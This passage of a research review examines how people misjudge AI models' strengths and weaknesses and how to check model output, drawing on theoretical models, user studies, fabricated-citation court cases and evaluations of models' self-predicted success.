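People can end up with an all-or-nothing choice even without a mistaken belief about ability. Gans shows this with a full mathematical version of the bridge described earlier. Tasks lie along a line, and the right answer changes unpredictably from one point to the next. The AI knows the answers at scattered points and estimates the ones in between. If two neighboring known points are a distance X apart, and a task is a distance d from one of them, the expected squared error is

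d(X − d)/X

This is zero at the known points and rises to X/4 halfway between them. Averaged over the whole gap, it is X/6.

If the AI has the right answer at λ randomly scattered points per unit of length, the average gap between those points is 1/λ. A user's task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the average gap around a task is 2/λ. The average error users experience is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the average error in a gap of average length.

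A perfect answer is worth 1 to the user, and doing without the AI is worth 0. An answer with expected squared error σ² is worth

1 − σ²/q

where q is the user's tolerance for error. It is low when mistakes are costly or hard to check. A user who can't tell which answers are reliable should use the AI for everything if q is at least 1/(3λ), and otherwise for nothing.

A user who could see the AI's error on each task would use the AI only where the error was below q. Gans's formulas give the following average gains per task.

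| Tolerance divided by average error | Using the AI for everything | Using it only where it is reliable enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Knowing where the model is reliable helps most in the second row, where using it for everything would leave the user no better or worse off than not using it. In the last row, the model is so good for the user's purposes that this knowledge adds almost nothing. The same model can belong in different rows for different users. Someone drafting party invitations can tolerate far more error than someone drafting a contract, so the contract writer has more to gain from knowing where the model is unreliable.

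Gans also considers users who learn these weak spots through experience. This learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways, because users can infer little about most other tasks from a result on one. A user who has learned to avoid a kind of task may also never discover that a newer model can do it. This user resembles the person in Dreyfuss and Raux's theory who never uses the AI and so never sees their mistake, except that the user's belief was once correct.

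Gans derives all of this from assumptions and doesn't test it on real users. The most important assumption here is that the AI's knowledge is scattered at random. Real models have some recognizable weaknesses, such as counting long rows of items, and a user who knows about them can avoid some of the gaps without seeing the whole map. The numbers in the table therefore illustrate the argument and don't estimate how much knowing where the gaps are is worth in practice.

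### When a better model leads to worse results

Qi and Wang's theory concerns how much of the work people keep for themselves. A worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then spends time t reviewing and correcting the result. The AI succeeds on its own with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is its scale and α is how much scale helps with this kind of task. If the AI fails, the worker fixes the result with probability 1 − e^(−t). The chance that the project succeeds is then

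1 − e^(−αs − t)

If setting up each project takes time t₀ and the worker has C hours in total, the expected number of successful projects is

(1 − e^(−αs − t)) · C/(t + t₀)

Spending more time on each project makes it more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker picks the time per project, t, that seems best, but may be wrong about α.

Suppose the worker has 100 hours and each project takes an hour to set up. The table shows the number of successful projects if the worker judges α correctly or thinks it is twice or half its true value.

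| AI's success rate on its own | Accurate worker | Worker who overestimates the AI | Worker who underestimates the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 20% | 35.6 | 33.8 | 35.3 |
| 30% | 38.5 | 30.0 | 37.8 |
| 40% | 42.8 | 40.0 | 40.9 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 45.2 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 20% to 30%, the worker who overestimates it completes fewer projects successfully than before, and fewer than they would with no AI. At a true rate of 30%, this worker thinks the AI succeeds 51% of the time, so they stop correcting its work and start 100 projects, of which 70 fail. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox and prove that it occurs over some range of AI scale whenever the worker overestimates α by a large enough factor.

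Underestimating the AI never causes such a reversal. The worker still gains from a better model, but gains less because they spend too long on each project.

Once the AI in this example succeeds half the time, overestimating it does no harm, because even a worker who judged it accurately would stop correcting its work. This is true only because a failed project wastes nothing but the time spent on it. If a failure could also lose a client, that worker would keep correcting the AI's work at somewhat higher success rates, where overestimating the AI could still do harm.

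The paradox resembles the reversals in human-deployed performance, where a better model can do worse on the tasks people choose to give it. But in Qi and Wang's theory, all projects are equally difficult. The harm comes from people doing less work themselves, so choosing the right tasks wouldn't prevent it.

Qi and Wang cite real cases, including the METR experiment, as motivation, but they don't test the theory on workers. The theory also assumes that workers overestimate α by the same factor however large the model becomes. If people notice the failures and adjust before the next model arrives, the drop could be smaller or disappear. Qi and Wang doubt that people will fully adjust, partly because new models often arrive within months and partly because people usually find out whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice.

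## Deciding which of the model's work to check

Few people have time to check everything a model produces, so they have to decide which parts to check. It makes sense to read the difficult parts of a colleague's work closely and skim the rest, because competent adults seldom get the simple parts wrong. A reviewer who expects a model to have human-like skills will check its work the same way. If the model makes many of its mistakes on steps that people find easy, those mistakes will be in the parts the reviewer skims.

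### An invented example

In this invented example, a model prepares a company's accounts in 100 steps. For a person, 80 of the steps are easy, such as copying a figure or counting invoices, and 20 are hard, such as deciding how to treat an unusual lease. The model gets 8% of the easy steps and 4% of the hard ones wrong, which makes 6.4 + 0.8 = 7.2 expected errors. A human accountant on the same job gets 1% of the easy steps and 15% of the hard ones wrong, which makes 0.8 + 3 = 3.8 expected errors. A reviewer has time to check 20 steps and spots every error in them.

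| Steps the reviewer checks | Model's errors caught, out of 7.2 | Accountant's errors caught, out of 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 hard steps | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 20 easy steps | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 20 steps at random | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Checking the hard steps catches most of the accountant's errors. In the model's work, checking the hard steps catches half as many errors as checking 20 easy steps, and fewer than checking steps at random.

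The reviewer will also feel safer than they should. If they think the model makes the same kinds of errors as the accountant, they will expect less than one error in the 80 easy steps they skipped, and a 45% chance of none. The true average is 6.4 errors, and the chance of none is about 0.1%. Checking the hard steps won't correct this belief, because they will usually find at most one error there. They may conclude that a model this good at the hard steps must be even better at the easy ones.

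Errors on hard steps may do more damage than errors on easy ones. If each does *c* times as much, checking the hard steps prevents 0.8*c* units of damage, compared with 1.6 for the easy steps, so the reviewer should check the hard steps instead when *c* is greater than 2. This would be the case if treating the lease wrongly did five times as much damage as miscopying a figure.

Checks also differ in how long they take and how well they work. The value of checking a step, per minute of the reviewer's time, is

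p · d · c / t

where p is the chance that the step is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer will notice, c is the cost of the error, and t is the time the check takes. Suppose the reviewer notices 95% of errors on easy steps but only half of those on hard steps, which also take four times as long to check. Errors on hard steps would then have to cost about 15 times as much before it made sense to check those steps first.

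Expecting a model to have human-like skills distorts a reviewer's estimate of how likely each step is to be wrong, but not their estimate of how much harm an error would do. A reviewer who checks the hard steps first may be doing so because errors there would do more harm, so this choice alone doesn't show that they expect the model to have human-like skills.

### Do reviewers check this way?

Researchers don't seem to have tested directly how people choose what to check, by giving reviewers a limited number of checks and recording where they use them. The best evidence is about people's beliefs, from the mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, in which people had the least confidence in ChatGPT on the questions that humans find hardest. A reviewer who acted on those beliefs would check those questions first.

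Checking the hard questions first would have done little harm in that experiment, though, because ChatGPT's error rate depended little on how hard people found the questions. A reviewer would have caught about as many errors by checking hard questions as by checking easy ones, although the hard ones would probably have taken longer. Within a single kind of work, such as programming, models usually fail more often on harder tasks, so it's right to start with the hard parts. The habit is most dangerous when a job mixes different kinds of task, for example when a model writes a complicated program and also counts several hundred items without using code.

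People who overtrust a model in general think all its work is better than it is, so they check too little of everything. Assuming the model has human-like skills is a different mistake, because people who make it may be right about the model's average quality and still check the wrong parts. To show that people are making this assumption, researchers have to show that their confidence or checking depends on how hard the work is for humans. Most research on reviewers doesn't measure that difficulty, so it can show that people overtrust a model but not why.

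### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Reviewers wouldn't need a theory of the model's skills if they could tell from an answer whether it was likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people in the United States. In the first experiment, 122 of them each read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

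The researchers compared participants' confidence in the model's answers with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to different responses. Participants never saw these numbers. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while participants' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

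Suppose GPT-3.5 gives 100 answers, 45 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 20. Checking 20 at random would find about 9 of the wrong answers. Checking the 20 that people trusted least would find about 11, and checking the 20 that the model was least confident about would find about 15. The last two figures are rough estimates, which assume that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers.

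Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. This is weaker evidence of overtrust than it seems, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, so even someone who knew how well it does on ordinary exam questions would probably have overestimated it here.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words, a short one had 34, and the shortest version had 9 and gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. So a reviewer who asks for a fuller explanation before deciding whether to check an answer may simply become more confident in it.

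People responded sensibly when the model's answers were worded as uncertain. Steyvers and colleagues estimated that matching this wording to the model's real confidence would help people recognize doubtful answers. But it wouldn't have made the participants' own answers to the exam questions more accurate, because they didn't know enough to improve on the model. When they overruled it, their answers were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they had rejected were right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful therefore helps only if the reviewer can check the answer.

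These results mostly show general overtrust. The researchers didn't compare people's confidence with how hard each question was for humans, so the skill assumption might have played a part without being detected. The effect of length suggests that participants were partly judging the writing, as the fluency explanation predicts.

### Following the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to give a reviewer a list of steps to check. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which steps depend on which. They used 15 simple math problems that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had both solved correctly. To find the real dependencies, they deleted one sentence from a model's reasoning, left the others in place, and had the model write a later sentence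 again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted one.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. For each question, they read a sentence from the model's reasoning and four earlier ones, and chose the earlier sentence whose deletion would change the later one. The average score was 29%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Readers who took longer did no better, nor did those who used AI more often. On the 25 questions where at least half the readers agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

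One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three sprints of 60 meters, three times a week. The task was to choose which earlier sentence in the model's work led to the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model wrote a different sentence, about what it should find first. A natural guess is an earlier sentence that gave the length of the sprints, but deleting it changed nothing because the problem itself still gave the length.

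As the example shows, the test measures whether readers can tell what influences the model's next sentence, which is not the same as what supports its conclusion. A reader could therefore fail the test but still be good at spotting a wrong calculation. The results matter more for reviewers who find an error and want to know where it came from. They may correct the step that seems responsible and assume the rest is sound, when a different step caused the error.

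Readers scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% on Qwen's. Guessing would score about 25%, so the Qwen result suggests that readers used some rule that often led them to the wrong sentence. Levy and colleagues think people read the text as they would read a person's account of their thinking. That would be a human-based expectation about how reasoning works, not about which tasks are hard. The researchers didn't test readers on reasoning written by people, so readers might do just as badly with that.

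### Knowing how the tool works

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, found signs that people who understand a tool better are worse at checking its work. They had 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants use one to write a cover letter. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use it, and the others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The assistant offered up to five suggestions at a time, and the researchers had arranged for two in every five to contain a spelling or grammar mistake.

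The people who had seen the longer video wrote letters with more errors for their length, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone. The researchers had predicted that people who saw the longer video would let fewer mistakes through, yet they reported a one-sided test. By a rough calculation, the difference in errors would pass a two-sided test as well (p ≈ 0.025).

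The groups also differed in their share of native English speakers, which could matter in a test of English grammar. Two-thirds of the people who saw the short video were native speakers, compared with 42% of those who saw the long one. The researchers found no sign that this affected which suggestions people accepted, but with 24 people in each group they could easily have missed an effect. The longer video may also have tired people.

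Rismani and colleagues suggest that feeling they understood the assistant led people to trust it too much, which would be general overtrust. They also mention that people who saw the longer video may have paid more attention to what the suggestions said than to surface mistakes. That would be closer to misdirected checking, since these people would have checked the difficult part of the writing and passed over what any careful writer gets right. But the researchers didn't measure what people paid attention to, and most people in both groups said they had noticed the mistakes.

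How people work with a chatbot may be a better sign of how well they check its answers than what they know about it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a chatbot's answers and recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who used it to solve a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. People who accepted more of the false information tended to skip the instructions and copy whole sections at once. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but then accepted what it had said. The follow-up answers come from the same source as the first ones, even though asking for them feels like checking.

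The people who caught more of the false information read the task carefully at the start and edited text after pasting it. These are correlations, and someone in a hurry might skip both steps without trusting the chatbot very much. The results show what overreliance looks like in practice, but not whether people trusted the chatbot more on tasks they found easy.

### Invented cases in court

Court filings contain many examples of people failing to check a model's work. In 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz had researched and written the filing, and his colleague Peter LoDuca had signed it.

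The error seems to follow naturally from assuming that the model has a human-like set of skills. People find it hard to construct a legal argument but easy to cite a case that exists. A junior lawyer who could write a plausible argument would hardly ever invent the cases in it, so a supervisor would concentrate on the argument and trust the citations.

Schwartz explained his mistake differently. He testified that he had believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, he had assumed it was "like a super search engine". Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, gave almost the same explanation for invented cases he got from Google's chatbot, Bard. He said he understood Bard to be "a super-charged search engine", according to a 2024 court record from the Southern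 District of New York.

These explanations fit the belief that the model is a computer much better than the belief that it is like a person. A search engine may find the wrong document, but it doesn't write a new one. Someone who thought of ChatGPT as a person might have been more suspicious, since people sometimes make things up.

Schwartz did run the right check on one of the cases, *Varghese*, but he explained away the result. He couldn't find the case and cited it anyway. He told the court he had thought it might be unpublished or difficult to access. It isn't clear whether he looked before the first filing or before a later one that attached the supposed decisions.

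LoDuca's review is a better example of misdirected checking. He told the court he had read the filing for "flow" and for "large grammatical errors", and he looked up none of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and there was no evidence that he had asked how Schwartz did the research. Such a review might have been enough for a careful colleague's draft, but LoDuca was checking for smooth, grammatical prose, which is what language models do best. He did rely on an assumption about human skills, but he applied it to Schwartz, not ChatGPT.

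Both men were explaining themselves to a judge who was deciding whether to punish them, so their accounts may be partly excuses. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, and didn't believe Schwartz's claim that he had misunderstood a standard legal abbreviation. Other lawyers have pleaded ignorance. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* quotes a court's account of one who said he hadn't checked his quotations because he hadn't known that AI often fabricates sources.

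Such cases have become common. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal AI vendor Vaquill (2026).

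Separate national counts are also large. Law360 Canada (2026) published a count of Canadian decisions that flagged nonexistent cases: 7 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October 2026 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

These counts don't measure how often AI invents cases or how often lawyers fail to check. More people now use AI for legal work, and judges have learned to look for invented citations. The counts also leave out lawyers who caught the errors in time. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases worldwide involve people representing themselves. Many of them may not know how to look up a decision. But people with legal experience can also fail to check. Charlotin's list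 includes an arbitrator in Quebec whose award a court annulled because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

The output of specialist legal software needs checking too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in research tools that look up documents before answering.

Checking that a case exists is quick, and it would have caught the errors in *Mata*. Checking that a real case supports the argument takes longer, because someone has to read the case. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents complained of fabricated quotations and invented legal claims. The lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Reviewers who learn to look only for nonexistent cases could miss this kind of error.

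### Dividing the checking between people and AI

If people and AI systems make different mistakes, each could check the work that the other is likely to get wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much this could help. They collected 3,957 questions of the kind that arise when people oversee AI, such as whether a model was lying, whether a planned action was unsafe and whether a factual claim was true. Three people answered each question without help, and the researchers compared the most common answer with that of Sonnet, an Anthropic model.

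| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time and people 62.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right 78.0% of the time. The researchers chose tasks on which models got less than 70% right, so these figures don't show how often people could correct a model's everyday work. People corrected the model relatively often on questions about deception, but the model did much better than people on questions about bias and fairness.

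It is hard to know whether to believe the people or Sonnet when they disagree. When only one of them is right, it is Sonnet 55% of the time, so always siding with Sonnet is hard to beat. A rule that picked the right side 70% of the time in such cases would raise overall accuracy to about 69.5%. The researchers tried many rules in 260 different setups, mostly based on how confident the people and the model were. On average, even the best rule in each setup was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using whichever was better overall, the people or the model.

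They also tried dividing the questions by content, using earlier findings about where people have an advantage. This recovered more of the human corrections than a rule based on how consistent the model's answers were, but it also replaced more of the model's correct answers. So a rough idea of what people and models are each good at may not be enough to decide whose answer to use on a particular question.

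Another approach is to let the AI help the human reviewers. In one version, Sonnet gave them three possible answers with reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini split each question into smaller parts and answered the ones it was confident about.

| How often people were right | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Questions Sonnet got wrong (three answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong (smaller parts) | 36.2% | 21.8% |
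| All questions (three answers) | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All questions (smaller parts) | 62.5% | 64.5% |

People corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes, which are what a reviewer is there to catch. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the questions the model got right. On one set of unsafe plans, people recognized 90% without help, but only 81% or 85% with it. The researchers caution that they can't be sure the help caused the drop, because other differences between the groups could have contributed.

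Deferring to the model in this way looks like general overtrust. The researchers didn't ask people what they thought the model was good at, or compare people's corrections with how hard each question was for humans. On two sets of questions, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. They didn't know which suggestion Sonnet preferred, so they must have found its wrong answers persuasive for some other reason.

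Using a second model as the reviewer has a different weakness, which is that both models may get the same questions wrong. The correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. People are therefore still useful as reviewers even when they are no more accurate than a second model, provided they judge independently. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it showed them search results and evidence but not its verdict.

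## Correcting mistaken expectations

The most direct way to correct a mistaken expectation about a model is to try the model on the work itself, including the parts that seem too easy to test. For example, employers should check that a model can copy a figure, although they don't check this with accountants, since nearly every adult can do it.

A short test without mistakes proves less than it seems to. If a model fails a fraction p of the time, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a perfect test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

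p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

After 30 successes in a row, the model could still have a failure rate of almost 10%. One failure in the 30 trials would raise that upper limit to about 15%. Someone who needs the model to be right 99% of the time, as they might for medical advice, would need about 300 trials without a failure.

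These limits apply only to the mix of tasks in the test. If 30 trials cover ten kinds of task equally, each kind gets three, and three successes rule out only very high error rates. In the invented accounting job, where the model got 8% of the easy steps wrong, 30 trials on easy steps would have a 92% chance of exposing at least one error. If 25 of those trials were on hard steps instead, the five left for easy steps would have only a 34% chance of exposing one.

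Repeating the same task also helps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency by running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is now the success rate on one task. A model that always succeeds at 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20 scores 1, while one that succeeds 80% of the time at every task scores 0.36. Both would get about 80% on an ordinary test, but a user could learn which tasks to avoid only with the first model.

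Researchers tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools. Over two years of releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability, which included consistency, handling reworded requests and predicting failure. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that a more accurate new version is also much more reliable.

If a test didn't resemble the real work, the model will later make more errors than the test's limit allowed. To notice this, someone has to keep checking a random sample of the model's output and rerun the test whenever the model changes.

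### Matching a model's abilities to a task

An ability profile is meant to predict how a model will do on tasks nobody has thought of yet, by describing models and tasks in the same terms. The best-developed method is ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers wrote 18 scoring guides, covering abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a question is. Each guide describes levels of demand from 0 to 5 and above. For example, a puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved behind their back might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

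A language model applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's score for each ability is the level of demand at which it succeeded half the time.

In a simplified example with four abilities, a model scores (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The profile predicts failure, because the task needs level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2. Comparing averages would hide this shortfall, since the model's average is 2.25 and the task's is 1.25.

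Factor analysis couldn't have produced these profiles because, as the ADeLe Team points out, it detects only abilities on which the tested models differ. If every model has an ability, or every model lacks it, the ability explains none of the variation in scores and doesn't appear in the results. Factor analysis would therefore miss a weakness that all current models share, which a user would want to know about.

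To predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a separate statistical program for each model, using the questions' demand levels and the model's past results. They measured the programs' accuracy with AUC, the chance that a program gives a higher prediction to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. The average AUC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions matched these programs on familiar tasks (0.84) but did slightly worse on unfamiliar tasks (0.79).

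These are good results for a method that doesn't use the model's answer. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who had read the answers scored only about 0.6, though the questions and models were different.

Microsoft's article on the method, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This figure looks like the AUC of 0.88 that the paper gives for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. The AUC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.85. An AUC of 0.88 also doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are right.

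The drop on unfamiliar benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, and it matters most to people who want to use a model for an unusual task. The 15 models are also old, and the newest is from around the start of 2025. A profile can miss a weakness that none of its scales describes. For example, none of ADeLe's 18 scales concerns spelling, so the method would probably rate counting the letters in a word as easy, regardless of how the word is split into tokens. It would then confidently predict success when the model miscounts.

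In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach for employers. They estimated eight abilities for six AI systems from Google and OpenAI. They also asked 410 employees to choose the five most important activities in their work and divide 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most for each activity. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities (on a logarithmic scale), weighted by those points.

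The result compares systems but doesn't give a probability of success, because the employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required. It also hardly distinguishes between activities, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18, with scores between about 4.1 and 4.6. The result might help an employer choose a system, but not decide which tasks to give it.

The weights may also reintroduce the assumption that models have human-like skills. All six systems were weakest at object permanence, which means keeping track of things that are out of view, but employees seldom chose it. Prunty and colleagues suspect that people don't notice themselves using it, and workers are unlikely to list a skill that all their coworkers have.

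Even when someone chooses such an ability, averaging can hide the weakness. The six systems averaged about 5.6 for factual memory, 4.0 for language and 0.3 for object permanence. An activity that depends 60% on memory and 40% on language would score 5.0. Giving object permanence 5% of the weight would lower the score only to 4.7, even if losing track of one item ruined the whole job. The researchers can make weak abilities count for more, but they have to decide how much. They checked the method on simulated systems with known abilities, not against results at work, and recommend it for choosing what to pilot.

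### Teaching people where the model fails

Users also need to know what the tests found. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of a set of exam questions. The researchers then taught the participants descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations), but participants got worse on some subjects.

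| Subject | Correct predictions before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The lessons mentioned nearly all the subjects on which people improved. On the others, people seem to have applied descriptions that didn't fit the question. The questions covered 15 categories, so each row is based on very few questions. The study also had no untaught group to show how much people would have improved just by seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because most of the online workers in a pilot had misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously.

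In an earlier trial of the same kind of teaching, people working with GPT-3.5 didn't answer more questions correctly afterward. Stringham and colleagues argue that correct answers were the wrong measure, since someone may know not to trust the model on a question and still be unable to answer it. That is a fair defense, but it also means that teaching people when to distrust a model won't always help them answer correctly.

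Teaching also works only if the failures form patterns that people can remember. The researchers looked for such patterns across 49 school mathematics skills, counting a skill as a weakness if the model got at least a third of the questions testing it wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such weaknesses, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%, so someone who learned about it would have no warning of the other 89% of the model's errors.

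Nobody seems to have taught people about one version of a model and then tested them on the next, so this comparison is the nearest thing to evidence on whether such lessons still apply after an update. If the number of weaknesses falls from five to one, some of the old lessons must be out of date, and people who still follow them may never discover what the new model can do, as in Gans's theory. An employer would have to retest the users as well as the model.

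Updating the lessons requires finding the new weaknesses quickly. Stringham and colleagues had AI systems describe a model's failures and scored the descriptions from 1 to 5 for how well they matched its known weaknesses. When they simply showed GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, its descriptions often scored close to 4. Descriptions from the more elaborate method used in the earlier trial never scored above 3.25, so some of the trial's participants may have learned inaccurate lessons.

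Feedback is another way to teach people. After 60 rounds of feedback in the experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, most participants divided the problems correctly, and more did so when the AI was presented as less human-like. However, real jobs have many more kinds of problem than the two in that experiment, and users often don't find out whether an answer was right.

Explanations seem to help less than one might hope. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people review an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which were wrong. For each claim, people could open two documents the system had used, and could accept the verdict or ask for more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain.

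| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right verdicts | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in acceptance weren't statistically significant, but people who had an explanation were significantly more likely to skip the evidence documents, perhaps because the explanation seemed to summarize them. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence is what helps people judge a system's output. That is plausible, since people accepted right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. But every group had the documents, so the trial can't show how people would have done without them.

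Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes this trial, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: whether it reflects what the model actually did, whether it makes sense to readers, and whether it helps them. An explanation that makes sense but doesn't reflect what the model did can increase readers' trust in a wrong answer. Even an accurate explanation covers only one answer, so reading why a system marked a claim about windmills as doubtful doesn't teach someone which other claims it will get wrong.

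### Asking the model what it can do

Users wouldn't need to learn a model's weaknesses if the model could warn them. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three leading models from late 2025 on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, they asked a second copy of the same model to estimate the first copy's chance of success before the work began, after reading the finished code, or after reading it with instructions to look for bugs.

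| | Actual success | Average estimate from finished code | AUC before work | AUC from finished code | AUC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models' estimates of their own success were far too high. The low AUCs are a bigger problem than this overconfidence, which a user who knew about it could easily correct, for instance by subtracting 38 points from every GPT estimate. The estimates the models made from the finished code barely separated successes from failures, so they would hardly help anyone decide which work to check.

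Estimates made before the work began were slightly better at this, although the models had less information then. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code made the models more confident, much as a well-written answer can persuade a person.

Telling the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 points but roughly doubled the cost of each review. GPT's confidence estimates fell by about the same amount whether or not the code worked, so the instruction made it more cautious but no better at spotting failures. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further when the code was wrong, which is what a user needs, but those results weren't statistically significant.

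In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested on 1,140 shorter programming tasks was overconfident, but most could predict their successes better than chance. Newer and more capable models weren't generally better at these predictions, although successive Claude models did improve.

In a second experiment, models could accept or decline nine programming jobs in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that a model could do about half of them. After seeing their own failures, some models, including several versions of Claude Sonnet, accepted fewer jobs and made more money. They had mostly become more cautious and were little better at telling which jobs they could do. All the models still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time. Their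 choices were roughly sensible given these predictions, so their poor decisions came mainly from predicting too much success.

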